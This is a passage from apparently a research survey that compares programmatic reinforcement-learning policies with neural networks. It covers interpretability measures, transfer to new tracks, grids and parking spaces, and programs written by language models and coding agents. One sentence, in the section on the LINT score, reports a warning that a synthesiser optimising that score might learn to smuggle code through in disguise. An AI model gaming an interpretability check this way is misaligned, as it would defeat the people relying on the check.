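AM and AO are the shares of machines and operations that are available. LD measures how uneven the machines' loads are, JD the jobs' remaining times, and ST the lengths of the remaining operations. When all five are 0.5, the first sum is 0.24 and the program picks the job with the most work remaining. If ST rises to 0.9, the first sum falls to −0.50 and the second is 0.60, so the program switches to the job with the fewest operations.

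The table shows how much longer the schedules took than the best known schedules on three groups of problems from a standard benchmark. The network in the third column chose among the same five rules. The neural scheduler builds and improves whole schedules, and the conventional solver had an hour per problem.

| Jobs × machines | Best single rule | Network choosing rules | ProRL program | Neural scheduler | Conventional solver |
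|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 17.7% | 17.0% | 9.1% | 6.5% | 0.02% |
| 50 × 15 | 15.5% | 14.0% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 0.0% |
| 100 × 20 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 3.9% |

ProRL beat the rule-choosing network in every group of the two main benchmarks, but it searched for a new program for each problem, with up to 10,000 trial schedules. The results therefore don't show that one short program can handle many factories. Its programs can be short partly because people had already invented the five rules and chosen the five inputs.

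### Linear laws that make robots walk

The walking robots in MuJoCo have strong policies without any `if` statements. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) trained linear laws for them. The weights form a matrix M, and the search improves them without calculating a gradient through a network:

1. Choose several random changes to the whole matrix.
2. For each change δ, run the robot once with M + νδ and once with M − νδ, where ν is a small number.
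3. Shift M towards the changes that raised the return, by more where the difference was larger.

The resulting laws earned high rewards on all the MuJoCo walking tasks. On Humanoid, a simulated human body, their average reward was over 11,500, the highest reported at the time. But the results varied a lot between runs, and many of the laws did not earn high rewards consistently.

*Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion on Sloped Terrains* (2020) used the same search for Stoch 2, a four-legged robot. Its policy is a single 20-by-11 matrix.

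Given these results, when we compare programs with networks, we shouldn't blame size alone if a linear law copied from a network does badly on one of these tasks.

A linear law is small but can still be hard to understand. The Stoch 2 matrix has 220 numbers, and every action depends on 11 of them at once.

### Programs that start from pixels

Small policies do much worse when their input is an image. An Atari network typically receives four successive screens of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. A ball can be anywhere on the screen, and a small movement changes which pixels it covers. If the ball were a single pixel, a tree that tested one pixel at a time might need 7,055 tests to find it on one screen. A linear law would need 254,016 coefficients for MsPacman's nine actions.

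In a language with loops, a program of a few lines could scan the screen for the ball's colour. This works only if nothing else has that colour, and few objects in a camera image can be picked out so easily. Neural networks handle camera images by learning patterns from many examples, and nobody knows how to write most of those patterns as short rules.

Researchers have therefore mostly given programs a processed description of the scene. Verma and colleagues used sensor readings, such as the car's distance from the centre line, and left images to later work. For Atari games, Kohler and colleagues used lists of objects, which reduced the input to 20 numbers for Pong, 180 for Seaquest and 452 for Breakout. The number of inputs still mattered. When Kohler and colleagues trained a model to predict how long a small policy took to compute an action, the number of inputs accounted for 81% of the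 total importance of the task's features. It accounted for 36% when they predicted the policy's size in bytes.

An object detector is part of the controller, but the usual measures of program size leave out its code. Any proof about the policy also depends on the detector reporting the right positions. The object list limits what the policy can take into account. If the list for Seaquest left out the oxygen level, a program without memory could not determine when to surface.

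A program can also be hard to understand if its inputs come from a learned detector, such as the one Qian and colleagues used for MsPacman. A reader can check whether the detector's seventh output is above a threshold without knowing what that output represents.

### Limits that researchers chose

Every program that Verma and colleagues published in 2018 has at most one `if`. They allowed up to five, so the limit doesn't explain why the programs were so short. They also preferred the program with fewer `if` statements when two nearly tied, and this may have had more effect. They reasoned that a car's starting position could account for a difference of less than a second. On CG-Speedway-1, adding an `if` saved only 0.04 seconds per lap, so under this rule they would have chosen the single PID controller in a direct comparison.

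ProRL limits its programs to a depth of four because people find large programs hard to understand. *Scheduling That Speaks* cites Carvalho and colleagues for the number four, but their limit applied to Karel programs, and they took it from LEAPS rather than deriving it from tests with readers. A depth of four also means different things in different languages. A full ProRL tree of that depth has 15 conditions with six numbers each, 90 in all.

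Without a tight limit, a decision tree trained to copy another policy can grow much larger than the task requires. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, the CartPole tree did so when allowed up to 1,024 leaves, and pruning reduced it to six without hurting its performance. Bastani and colleagues had already solved CartPole using a tree with a single question. The MountainCar tree, by contrast, stopped growing at 340 leaves even when the limit was 2,048.

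Raising a program's size limit and measuring the return directly tests whether the limit reduces performance. Qiu and Zhu did this for their Ant maze and found little gain beyond five levels. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, where even 1,024 leaves were probably too few, a fixed-action tree that performs well is likely too large for anyone to read in full.

### Two senses of simulatability

Kohler and colleagues' two measurements are based on the idea of simulatability. Lipton (2016) pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that this can refer either to the size of the whole model or to the work needed for one output. The table shows both for four policies.

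| Policy | Whole policy | Work for one action |
|---|---|---|
| Linear law for HalfCheetah | 102 coefficients | 102 multiplications |
| Balanced tree with 1,024 leaves | 1,023 questions | 10 comparisons |
| Fixed-action tree for the sum of four readings | 159,999 questions | 16 to 20 comparisons |
| Maze tree for 100 obstacles | up to 40,804 rectangles | about 20 questions |

Someone investigating a single crash has to follow only the path the controller took, so the work of tracing one action matters most to them. An engineer who must approve the controller before anyone uses it needs to understand the whole policy.

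Lipton concluded that no type of model is interpretable in itself, and that a deep tree or a long list of rules can be less transparent than a compact network. Kohler and colleagues similarly found that how trees and networks compared depended on which of two measurements they used. Trees computed an action faster than networks, but a network could be shorter than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

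However, computing time is an imperfect measure of human effort. A processor multiplies two decimals almost as easily as it compares them. A person can make ten comparisons in under a minute but would need much longer for 102 multiplications, so the timings probably understate how much harder formulas are for people.

Lipton also distinguished decomposability, which requires each input, number and calculation to have its own meaning. The MsPacman tree is not decomposable because its 16 inputs have no names, even if a person can follow every branch.

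### Studies with human readers

Kohler and colleagues summarise user studies that found decision trees easier to understand than equation-based models, among which they include linear laws, oblique trees and networks. People's ratings of trees also varied with tree size. But the studies mostly concerned classification, such as predicting a protein's function, where the model gives one answer per case. A control policy acts thousands of times, and each action changes the next situation, so a reader may work out every action correctly and still not foresee, for example, that a car will drift off the road.

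*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports a study with a control task, in which thirty people trained in reinforcement learning used a decision tree to work out the next action in situations from MsPacman. The study recorded their speed and accuracy, and after four trials they rated their trust in the tree. Since everybody saw the same kind of model, the study can't show whether a tree is easier to follow than a formula, or a small tree easier than a large one. The trust ratings also don't measure understanding, because a person can trust a policy they have misread.

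The survey in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) asked respondents what a formula outputs and how it behaves when one variable changes within a range. The second kind of question is closer to an engineer's problem. For the 2018 accelerator program, an engineer would ask how the throttle changes as the car moves from the centre line towards the edge, and calculating a single action doesn't show this.

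### A language model as the reader

Studies with programmers are expensive, so Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, used the language model GPT-4 as a substitute. Their score, called LINT, takes four steps:

1. One copy of the model receives a program and explains it in ordinary language, without programming terms or line-by-line instructions.
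2. Another copy checks the explanation for programming terms, and asks for a new one if it finds any.
3. A third copy tries to rebuild the program from the explanation.
4. The researchers compare the behaviour of the original with the best of five attempts to rebuild it.

The restrictions on the explanation are essential because, without them, the model could describe even a neural network by listing its weights, and the rebuilt network would match the original perfectly even though nobody had understood it.

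Bashir and colleagues tested the score on 20 synthesised and 10 human-written programs for the strategy game MicroRTS. They made the programs harder to read by adding lines that had no effect on the game. The table shows how often the rebuilt program chose the same action as the original, and how often it got the same result against ten opponents.

| Programs | Useless lines added | Same action | Same result |
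|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesised | 0 | 95% | 84% |
| Synthesised | 10 | 87% | 71% |
| Synthesised | 23 | 73% | 49% |
| Written by people | 0 | 98% | 95% |
| Written by people | 38 | 92% | 84% |
| Written by people | 71 | 85% | 80% |

With 23 useless lines, the rebuilt programs matched the originals' choice of action 73% of the time, the same rate as a different program picked at random from the set.

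Bashir and colleagues still regard user studies as the gold standard. A language model may have more information about strategy games than a beginner, or less about an unusual policy language than its designers. The score also depends on the model, and GPT-4 is now old. A stronger model could probably rebuild longer programs, which would raise the score without making the programs any easier for a person to follow. Bashir and colleagues also warn against using the score as a synthesiser's goal, since the system might then learn to pass on the code in disguise.

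### Whether length measures readability

In the MicroRTS test, longer programs were harder to explain, but their extra lines were there to confuse the reader. Another test by the same researchers gave the opposite result. It compared ten simple C programs, for tasks such as sorting, with programs that did the same jobs but had won a contest for unreadable code. GPT-4 rebuilt all the clear programs and none of the contest entries. To list the subsets of a set, the clear program uses 13 lines and the unreadable one uses four.

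Length is a reasonable measure of how easy programs are to follow when they use the same language and the same well-understood inputs. Among trees that test speed and position, one with six leaves is almost certainly easier to follow than one with 1,024. Length can mislead when the languages differ. Qiu and Zhu's maze program has three branches, but its four commands for walking are neural networks, and a linear law takes one line if the entries of its matrix aren't counted.

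Misleading names can also make a short program harder to understand. In ProRL, the input LD stands for "machine load balance", but its value rises as the loads become less balanced. A reader who relied on the name would read the sign of every LD coefficient backwards.

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* acknowledges that people may find a larger tree more readable if its questions are clearer. The same applies to the first line of the 2018 racing program. For a road ten metres wide, an engineer could write its test as:

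```
offset_in_metres = 5 * TrackPos
car_is_centred = abs(offset_in_metres) < 0.005
if car_is_centred:
```

This version is two lines longer and behaves in the same way, but a reader can see at once how narrow the band is.

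## Performance outside the training environment

Researchers accepted lower training scores from synthesised programs partly because they expected small programs to cope better than neural networks with out-of-distribution situations, meaning those that training did not cover. Early experiments in racing, grid worlds and parking supported this expectation. Later work traced much of the programs' advantage to how the experimenters had trained the networks.

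### Unfamiliar race tracks

In 2018, Verma and colleagues took the program and the network from each of their two training tracks and raced them on two other tracks of similar difficulty.

| Trained on | Raced on | Program, lap time | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | CG track 2 | 101 s | crashed after 1,608 m |
| CG-Speedway-1 | E-Road | 112 s | crashed after 1,902 m |
| Aalborg | Alpine 2 | 197 s | crashed after 1,688 m |
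| Aalborg | Ruudskogen | 200 s | crashed after 3,232 m |

The programs' performance suffered little on new tracks. The program trained on CG-Speedway-1 earned an average reward per step of 115 there, 110 on CG track 2 and 98 on E-Road. The program trained on Aalborg earned more on both new tracks (67 and 58) than on Aalborg itself (55).

The researchers suggest that a well-designed sketch acts as a regulariser, a restriction that stops a policy from fitting its training data too closely. A network with hundreds of thousands of weights can adapt its actions to the bends of one track, but the steering program has nowhere to store the position of a particular bend, so it steers by the same rule on every track.

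### Blocked sensors

Verma and colleagues also simulated faulty equipment. At random moments during a race, they blanked out the readings for engine speed and track position. The table shows how far each car drove before it crashed.

| Track | Chance of blocking | Program | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | 50% | 1,976 m | 21 m |
| CG-Speedway-1 | 90% | 200 m | 17 m |
| Aalborg | 50% | 1,477 m | 71 m |
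| Aalborg | 90% | 287 m | 20 m |

The researchers chose these two sensors because the programs depend on them. The network had 27 others, so its early crashes are surprising. It may have crashed because it was trained with working sensors, and a blank reading was unlike anything in its training. Training with faulty sensors might have helped, but the experiment did not test this.

### A more cautious reward

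Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the networks crashed on new tracks because they had learned to drive too fast. A car that never needs to slow down on its training track has no reason to learn how to slow down for a sharp bend. This is why they halved β, the weight on forward speed, when they retrained the networks. With the speed V taken out as a common factor, the reward is:

reward = V × (β cos θ − sin θ − |trackPos|)

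Driving faster raises the reward only when the part in brackets is positive. With the original β of 1, extra speed raises the reward for a car pointing straight along the track anywhere between the centre line and the edge. With β = 0.5, it does so only in the inner half of that range and lowers the reward further out. On the centre line, extra speed now lowers the reward once the car points more than about 27 degrees away from the track's direction, compared with 45 degrees when β was 1.

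Fewer than half of the cautious networks learned to finish a lap of their training track. The next table compares those that did with the earlier policies. Lap times omit fractions of a second.

| Trained on | Policy | Policies tested | Training lap | Finished on new tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | Program | 3 | 61 s | 3 on CG track 2, 3 on E-Road |
| CG-Speedway-1 | Network, original reward | 3 | 54 s | none |
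| CG-Speedway-1 | Network, cautious reward | 13 | 77 s | 10 on CG track 2, 9 on E-Road |
| Aalborg | Program | 3 | 158 s | 3 on Alpine 2, 3 on Ruudskogen |
| Aalborg | Network, original reward | 3 | 109 s | none |
| Aalborg | Network, cautious reward | 4 | 144 s | 4 on Alpine 2, 4 on Ruudskogen |

A network can therefore transfer to new tracks, but the samples are small. Four successes out of four would still occur one time in twenty if the true success rate were only 47%, and so would three out of three if it were 37%.

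The failed training runs wasted computing time, but an engineer can spot them on the training track and discard them. The networks that finished CG-Speedway-1 and then crashed on other tracks are more worrying, because an engineer who checked only that they finished the training track would have missed the problem. Three crashed on CG track 2 and four on E-Road.

Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that the programs from NDPS and PROPEL would also stop transferring if a search could optimise them better for their training tracks. If so, weak optimisation explains both their slow laps and their safe driving on new tracks, and a stronger synthesiser could make them faster but less safe on new tracks. The cautious networks on Aalborg beat the program's lap time and still transferred, so the trade-off isn't strict.

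*Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten, 2026) describes a more recent neural policy that adapts while driving in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. This single policy receives no description of the car, so it has to adapt using its recent observations and actions. Grooten found that it transferred reliably to conditions outside its training, including unfamiliar vehicles. Unlike the TORCS tests, which changed the road, these tests changed the vehicle.

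### Karel on a larger grid

LEAPS searched for programs on grids of 8 by 8 or 12 by 12 squares, and Trivedi and colleagues then tested those programs on grids of 100 by 100. They compared the programs with a decision tree made by VIPER and with a recurrent network, which has a memory and had the same local sensors as the programs. Each entry gives the score on the small grid, then on the large one.

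| Task | LEAPS program | Recurrent network | VIPER tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.13 → 0.00 | 0.02 → 0.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 | 0.69 → 0.10 |
| FourCorners | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.36 → 0.37 | 0.40 → 0.40 |
| TopOff | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.63 → 0.15 | 0.30 → 0.03 |
| Harvester | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.02 | 0.51 → 0.04 |

Writing a policy as a program helps it transfer only if the search has found the right loop. The programs kept their full scores on StairClimber and Maze, where a loop such as "keep going until you reach the marker" works at any size. On TopOff, the robot has to add a marker wherever the bottom row already has one. The small grid had about three such places on average, and the program repeated its routine three times, which is too few for a row nearly ten times as long. The Harvester program was a plain list of fewer than 50 actions, so it could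 pick up at most about 0.5% of the markers on the large grid.

Trivedi and colleagues also tested networks that received the whole grid. The standard one accepts only one grid size, so they retrained it from scratch on the large grid, where it scored 0.01 or less on every task. That result measures how hard it is to learn on the large grid, not transfer. A second network accepted any grid size, so they could test it on the large grid without retraining. Its score on Maze fell from 0.97 to 0.01.

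Another test kept the grids small but limited training to some of the marker arrangements. With 5% of the arrangements, the LEAPS program for TopOff still scored 0.67, but the one for Harvester fell from 0.45 to 0.01. The VIPER tree for Harvester fell only from 0.51 to 0.44.

Rajabpour and colleagues trained a simpler network for Karel, with one layer of 32 or 64 units. It had no memory, so they added its last action to the local sensor inputs. This helps because a robot on a staircase can receive the same sensor readings going up and going down. *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* reports that this network transferred to the large grids and did better than LEAPS.

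The simple network's small number of possible inputs helps explain this result. Its four yes-or-no sensors have 16 combinations of readings, and with five possible last actions that makes 80 inputs. A larger grid produces the same 80 inputs, possibly in a different order, so the network may already have learned a suitable action for each one. In a maze, for example, it can learn to follow the wall on its right, which works in larger mazes of the same kind. A network that receives the whole larger grid gets inputs that were not in its training data.

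The simple network needed a lot of tuning. The researchers listed 216 combinations of training settings, with three runs for each, and chose the one that scored best on the small grids. Four other combinations also transferred perfectly on StairClimber, Maze and TopOff, so the result did not depend on a single lucky choice.

### Getting out of a parking space

Some tasks require a policy to repeat a manoeuvre more often than it did in training. Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, studied such tasks using state machines. In their parking task with a boxed-in car, the gap between the parked cars was 12 to 13.5 metres in training and 11 to 12 metres in the test. The smaller gaps require more movements.

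State machines are hard to learn directly, because a small change to a switching condition can alter everything that follows. Inala and colleagues used a method called adaptive teaching:

1. For several starting positions, a teacher uses a model of the car's physics to calculate a plan. Each plan is a fixed series of actions with durations, and contains no loops.
2. The student, a state machine, learns to reproduce all the plans. The algorithm assigns each part of a plan to a mode and looks for conditions that explain when the plan moves on.
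3. The teacher calculates new plans, which score higher if they resemble what the student would do. Steps 2 and 3 repeat.

The state machine can then represent a three-movement plan and a five-movement plan as the same loop, which also works for a space that needs nine movements.

The study compared the state machines with PPO networks on eight tasks. Each type was trained five times, and for the first six tasks, the run that did best in training was tested.

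| Task | Training | Test | State machine | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 12–13.5 m gap | 11–12 m gap | always succeeded | transferred poorly |
| Quadcopter | 40 m course | 80 m course | some late collisions | transferred poorly |
| Quadcopter, unseen obstacles | 60 m course | 120 m course | some late collisions | poor in training too |
| CartPole | 5 s, pole length 0.5 | 300 s, pole length 1.0 | always succeeded | transferred poorly |
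| Pendulum | 1–1.5 kg | 1.5–5 kg | always succeeded | transferred, but slower |
| Swimmer | segment length 1 | segment length 0.75 | always succeeded | transferred, but slower |
| Acrobot | lighter links | heavier links | transferred | transferred |
| MountainCar | stronger engine | weaker engine | transferred | transferred |

The networks failed mainly when the test lasted longer or needed more manoeuvres, and performed better when only a physical property changed. On Pendulum, the state machine pushes in whichever direction the pendulum is already swinging, a simple rule that works for both light and heavy pendulums.

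Adding tighter spaces to the network's training did not solve the parking problem. Inala and colleagues found that its test score rose at first and then fell, because the network had trouble learning the training spaces themselves.

Rajabpour and colleagues repeated the parking experiment with more runs and trained the networks with a different algorithm, DQN, which had done better than PPO in their early trials. They counted a policy as perfect if it succeeded from all 100 starting positions.

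| Policy | Runs | Perfect in training | Perfect in tighter spaces | Average success, training | Average success, tighter spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State machine | 30 | 2 | 2 | 26% | 16% |
| Network | 15 | 6 | 0 | 86% | 18% |

On average, the networks did slightly better even in the tighter spaces. But an engineer would use the best policy, and only state machines were perfect there. Of the eight policies that were perfect in training, only two stayed perfect, and both were state machines. If the type of policy made no difference, this would happen by chance once in 28 times, so the evidence is suggestive but weak.

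Only two of 30 runs were perfect, so a researcher who trains five state machines has about a 29% chance of getting at least one reliable one. Inala and colleagues may have been lucky with their five, or the two groups' implementations may differ.

The 2025 preprint by Rajabpour and colleagues described programs as slightly better than neural networks at parking, and both as unreliable. The 2026 conference version concludes that networks with a few changes to their training can match or exceed the programs' transfer on all three benchmarks, TORCS, Karel and Parking.

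### Expressivity and discoverability

*Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* sets out two conditions for transfer. The class of policies must contain one that works in the new situations (expressivity), and the learning algorithm must be able to find it (discoverability). Inala and colleagues had proposed a similar pair in 2020, "realizable" and "identifiable", and argued that state machines had an advantage because they are biased towards repeating behaviour.

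In TORCS, both a PID program and a neural network can represent a cautious driving policy. Gradient descent found a faster policy under the original reward, and the new reward made the cautious one easier to find. In Karel, a network that received the whole grid as input could in principle ignore distant squares, but training did little to encourage this. Removing those squares from the input meant the network no longer had to learn to ignore them.

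A policy language often automatically limits how a program can use its inputs. In the parking program, each condition for changing mode tests a single measurement, such as the distance to the car in front. A network normally combines all its inputs, and can learn to rely on one that happened to correlate with the right action in training. To prevent this, someone has to know which inputs to remove or how to change the reward. But the programs also relied on human knowledge. In TORCS, for example, people had chosen PID control before the search began.

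### Mazes that need a growing memory

The 2025 preprint proposed testing programs on tasks that need a stack or a queue. Both are lists that a program can lengthen as it runs, but it removes the newest item first from a stack and the oldest first from a queue. The preprint's example is SparseMaze, whose corridors are two squares wide, so following a wall may not lead to the goal.

Breadth-first search finds the shortest route with a queue:

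1. Put the starting square in the queue.
2. Take the oldest square from the queue. If it is the goal, stop.
3. Otherwise, add each free neighbouring square that has not been in the queue before, together with the route to it.
4. Repeat from step 2.

The search reaches all squares one move away before any two moves away, so the first route it finds to the goal is a shortest one. It also has to store the squares it has visited, up to 400 on a 20 by 20 grid and 10,000 on a 100 by 100 grid. The program's list can grow to that size, but the recurrent network in the experiment had a memory of 64 numbers, whatever the size of the maze. In theory a recurrent network can carry out any computation, but Rajabpour and colleagues note that in practice such networks have trouble learning to use a stack or a queue.

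After 21 rounds, a search that used a language model to write candidate programs produced one that implements breadth-first search. This program scored perfectly on both the small grid and the larger one, while the network did about equally badly on both.

This is weak evidence about transfer, because the network had not learned the small maze. The program also had the full map. A robot that senses only nearby squares can't jump between distant parts of the maze as breadth-first search does. Rajabpour and colleagues point to iterative deepening as an alternative, in which the robot explores every route up to a certain length, backs up along the route stored on its stack, and then tries again with a higher limit. A fairer experiment would give both policies the same information and start from a network that can solve small mazes.

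*Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong, 2026) comes closer to that experiment by testing language models on shortest-path problems. The models did well on new maps but consistently failed when the routes became longer. Extra computation when answering improved their results but did not fix this failure. A correct breadth-first search can handle longer routes, limited only by the computer's time and memory.

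### Predicting and repairing failures

A reader can sometimes see from a program's code why it depends on its training conditions. The TopOff program, for example, repeats a routine three times, so a reader could predict that it would fail on a longer row. By contrast, Rajabpour and colleagues found out which cautious networks would crash on E-Road by running them there.

A person can also correct a program without retraining it. Inala and colleagues improved their parking program by hand, increasing the steering angle in one mode and letting the car get closer to the neighbouring cars before it changed direction.

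Trivedi and colleagues had three people who could program but did not know Karel edit three imperfect LEAPS programs, with half an hour for each program. The participants raised the average reward by 97% with up to three changes per program, and by 125% with up to five. They worked on the original small grids, so it remains untested whether they would have noticed and fixed a program that works only at one grid size.

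## Programs written by language models and coding agents

The searches described so far changed programs at random, fitted them to a network's actions or tuned a fixed chain of conditions. A language model can instead write a plausible program directly and revise it using a record of how it performed. By 2026, these programs matched or beat neural policies on many benchmarks, but neural policies still performed clearly better on some Atari games and several robot tasks.

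### Guessing likely programs

A blind search rarely gets beyond short programs, because there are too many longer ones to try. A language model has learned from human code, so it mostly proposes programs that a person might have written. The hill climbing of Carvalho and colleagues had a budget of a million Karel programs. In its Atari experiments, *Code to Control* tried only 20 per run, with this loop:

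1. A language model receives a description of the observations and actions, and writes a program.
2. The program plays one episode.
3. The model receives the program, a record of the episode and the score, and writes a new version.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the system keeps the best program it has seen.

In Pong, an early program moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and lost by 8 points. The record showed the paddle repeatedly arriving late. The next version aimed for the ball's future position, and won by 18. In simplified form, its rule is:

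```
predicted_y = ball.y + 5 * ball.dy
if paddle.y < predicted_y - 4:  return "down"
if paddle.y > predicted_y + 4:  return "up"
return "noop"
```

Heights increase down the screen, so if the ball is at 100 and drops 3 pixels per step, the paddle heads for 100 + 5 × 3 = 115. Random editing would have produced this change only by selecting the ball's velocity, multiplying it by a sensible number and adding the result in the right place. The language model made the whole change in one edit because it could use the record to locate the fault.

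Program length matters less when a language model does the search. A 60-line program built from familiar parts is not much harder for the model to propose than a short one, and later edits can leave most of it unchanged. The edits are still guesses, though, and 72% of the 360 Atari episodes in the study scored below the best earlier program in the same run.

### From guided search to evolved code

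Researchers at first combined language models with the older methods. *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* describes LLM-GS, in which a language model writes policy code. LLM-GS then translates the code into a small, restricted policy language and improves it by hill climbing. The model supplies a good starting point, but the final program still has to fit the restricted language.

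In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025) had a language model improve programs written in ordinary Python. People supplied an outline of each program, with separate functions for tasks such as predicting the ball's path, and the model rewrote the functions.

| Game | Program | DQN network | PPO network | Lines at start | Lines in best program |
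|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 19 | 49 | 131 |
| Breakout | 353 | 302 | 443 | 95 | 125 |
| Space Invaders | 1,200 | 1,383 | 939 | 117 | 146 |

The programs were competitive with the networks and far longer than the racing programs of 2018. Their performance depended on the feedback the model received. When the model received only rewards from short stretches of Pong, the score stalled at 7. It reached 21 after the researchers added the result of a full game and some written advice.

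In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) kept a population of ten programs for LunarLander and used a language model to alter and combine them. They compared three ways of prompting the model, each with about 45 calls. Prompts with episode statistics, failure descriptions and task hints led to an average reward of 67, compared with 9 and 6 for the other two ways. A run with 200 calls produced a 59-line program with different rules for high, middle and low altitudes.

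That program averaged 144, compared with 214 for a PPO network with about the same amount of practice. Guo and colleagues emphasise that the program succeeded in 70% of episodes and the network in 60%. If they measured success over the ten episodes they used for scoring, the difference is one landing. The network also scored well below the 283 that Hu and colleagues' PPO network reached.

Programs can also compete with language models that choose every action themselves. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) used a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to write programs for 16 one-player text games. The programs averaged 0.870, compared with 0.844 for the larger GPT-5.2 using extended reasoning at each move. GPT-5.2 did better on five games and the programs on three. Playing the test games with two versions of GPT-5.2 cost about $640, while running the programs cost almost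 nothing.

### Breakout, one repair at a time

In these studies, a fixed procedure determined what the language model received and when. A coding agent can choose which experiments to run. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) used OpenAI's coding agent Codex with the model GPT-5.4. Weng first asked for a program that solves Breakout and got a mediocre one. He then asked the agent to maintain a complete experimental set-up, with a log of every trial, videos of failures and tests to protect earlier gains. Weng calls this process heuristic learning.

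The agent found the ball, paddle and bricks on the screen by colour, then looked for bytes in the console's memory that tracked their positions. The program uses these positions to predict where the ball will come down:

landing point = ball's position + sideways speed × (height above paddle / falling speed)

A ball that is 60 pixels above the paddle and falls 3 pixels per step reaches the paddle's height in 20 steps. If it also moves 2 pixels to the right per step, it lands 40 pixels further right, unless it bounces off a wall. The program accounts for these bounces.

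The first version scored 99. After the agent removed a deliberate offset from its aim, it scored 387, but then the ball settled into a repeating path that never hit another brick. Three repairs followed:

1. **From 387 to 507.** After 1,024 steps without a reward, the program shifts its aim by 12 pixels one way, then 12 the other way, then 6 each way. The ball leaves the paddle differently and the loop breaks.
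2. **From 507 to 839.** When a fast ball was already low, the paddle aimed too far ahead and drifted away from it. The program now aims only three steps ahead in this case.
3. **From 839 to 864.** Late in the game, the shift from the first repair sometimes pulled the paddle away from the ball. The program now reduces the shift over the last eight steps before contact, so with four steps left, 12 pixels become 6. It also corrects for a one-step delay in the paddle's movement.

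The final program reached the maximum Breakout score of 864 in all three test episodes. The agent later replaced the memory readings with positions found in the screen image, and this version reached 864 after 14,504 steps of play. Weng warns that this figure doesn't show how much play is needed to learn the game from images, because the agent had already worked out the rules using the console's memory.

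### Ant and HalfCheetah with a built-in simulator

Weng's agent also wrote a program for the MuJoCo Ant, which has eight motors. The first version used a rhythmic gait in which sine waves set each joint's target angle, and it scored 2,292. Corrections for the robot's heading and more detailed waves raised the score to 3,162.

The agent then added model-predictive control, a method that plans a short time ahead. At each step, the program simulates many small random corrections to the gait, applies the first step of the best one and plans again. After further tuning, the program averaged 6,006 over five episodes, which Weng says is in the range of common deep reinforcement learning results. A HalfCheetah program that also plans ahead averaged 11,837.

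Both programs contain a copy of the physics simulator and run it before every action, whereas a standard PPO network has no simulator and selects each action from the observation alone. One version of the planner simulated 48 corrections of eight steps each, or 384 simulated steps for every real one. A single 1,000-step episode therefore needed 384,000 simulated steps. This is more than three times the 106,300 steps logged for the entire search, so the log evidently leaves out the steps inside the planner.

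The score of 3,162 is therefore the better measure of what the agent achieved on Ant with rules alone. On a physical robot, the planner would also need a simulator that models the robot accurately and runs fast enough for real-time control.

### Fifty-seven Atari games

Breakout has simple geometry, so Weng ran the same process on a standard set of 57 Atari games. Without human advice during the runs, the agent wrote programs for each game three times from the screen image and three times from the console's memory, for a total of 342 runs.

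To compare different games, researchers usually convert each score to a human-normalised score:

(score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score)

If random play earns 2 points and a person earns 30, a program that earns 16 has a normalised score of 0.5. The table gives the median normalised score across the games.

| Policy | Near 1 million steps | Near 10 million steps |
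|---|---|---|
| Programs using the screen | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Programs using the memory | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| PPO (OpenAI Baselines) | clearly lower | 0.88 |
| PPO (CleanRL) | clearly lower | 0.92 |

The programs improved much faster at first, but the networks had overtaken them by 10 million steps. When Weng took the better of the two kinds of input for each game, the programs' median rose to 0.83, between the final scores of the two versions of PPO, 0.80 and 0.98. Taking the best of six runs for each game gives 1.18, but this favours lucky runs. The step counts also leave out the computing the language model needed to read logs and write code.

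Results varied widely around the median. The programs were relatively strong on Asterix, Centipede, Bowling and Tennis, among others. PPO was far ahead on Atlantis, VideoPinball, UpNDown, Assault, RoadRunner and StarGunner.

### Controlling fluids on an equal budget

Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem set stricter rules in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (2026). In their 13 tasks, a controller uses jets, heaters or moving walls to influence a simulated fluid. The coding agents had the same total number of simulator steps as the networks, and abandoned trials counted in full. The programs could not contain a trained network, read the simulator's hidden variables or copy the simulator to look ahead.

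The best program beat the best of three reinforcement learning algorithms on eight tasks, tied on two and lost on three. In a turbulent channel, the program reduced drag by almost 40%, compared with about 30% for the network.

One task is to calm the waves in a thin film of liquid with five jets. Each jet has a sensor window that measures the flow just upstream, where a value of 1 is the undisturbed flow. The program computes four quantities from each window:

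- `mean` is the average flow minus 1.
- `slope` is the last reading minus the first.
- `curve` is the middle reading minus the average of the first and last.
- `end` is the last reading minus 1.

With rounded constants, the control law for jet number j is:

```
shape  = mean - 0.585*slope + 0.922*curve - 0.228*end
target = 0.026 - 0.348 * 0.95^(j-1) * (shape 11 steps ago)
action = 0.84 * (previous action) + 0.16 * target
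```

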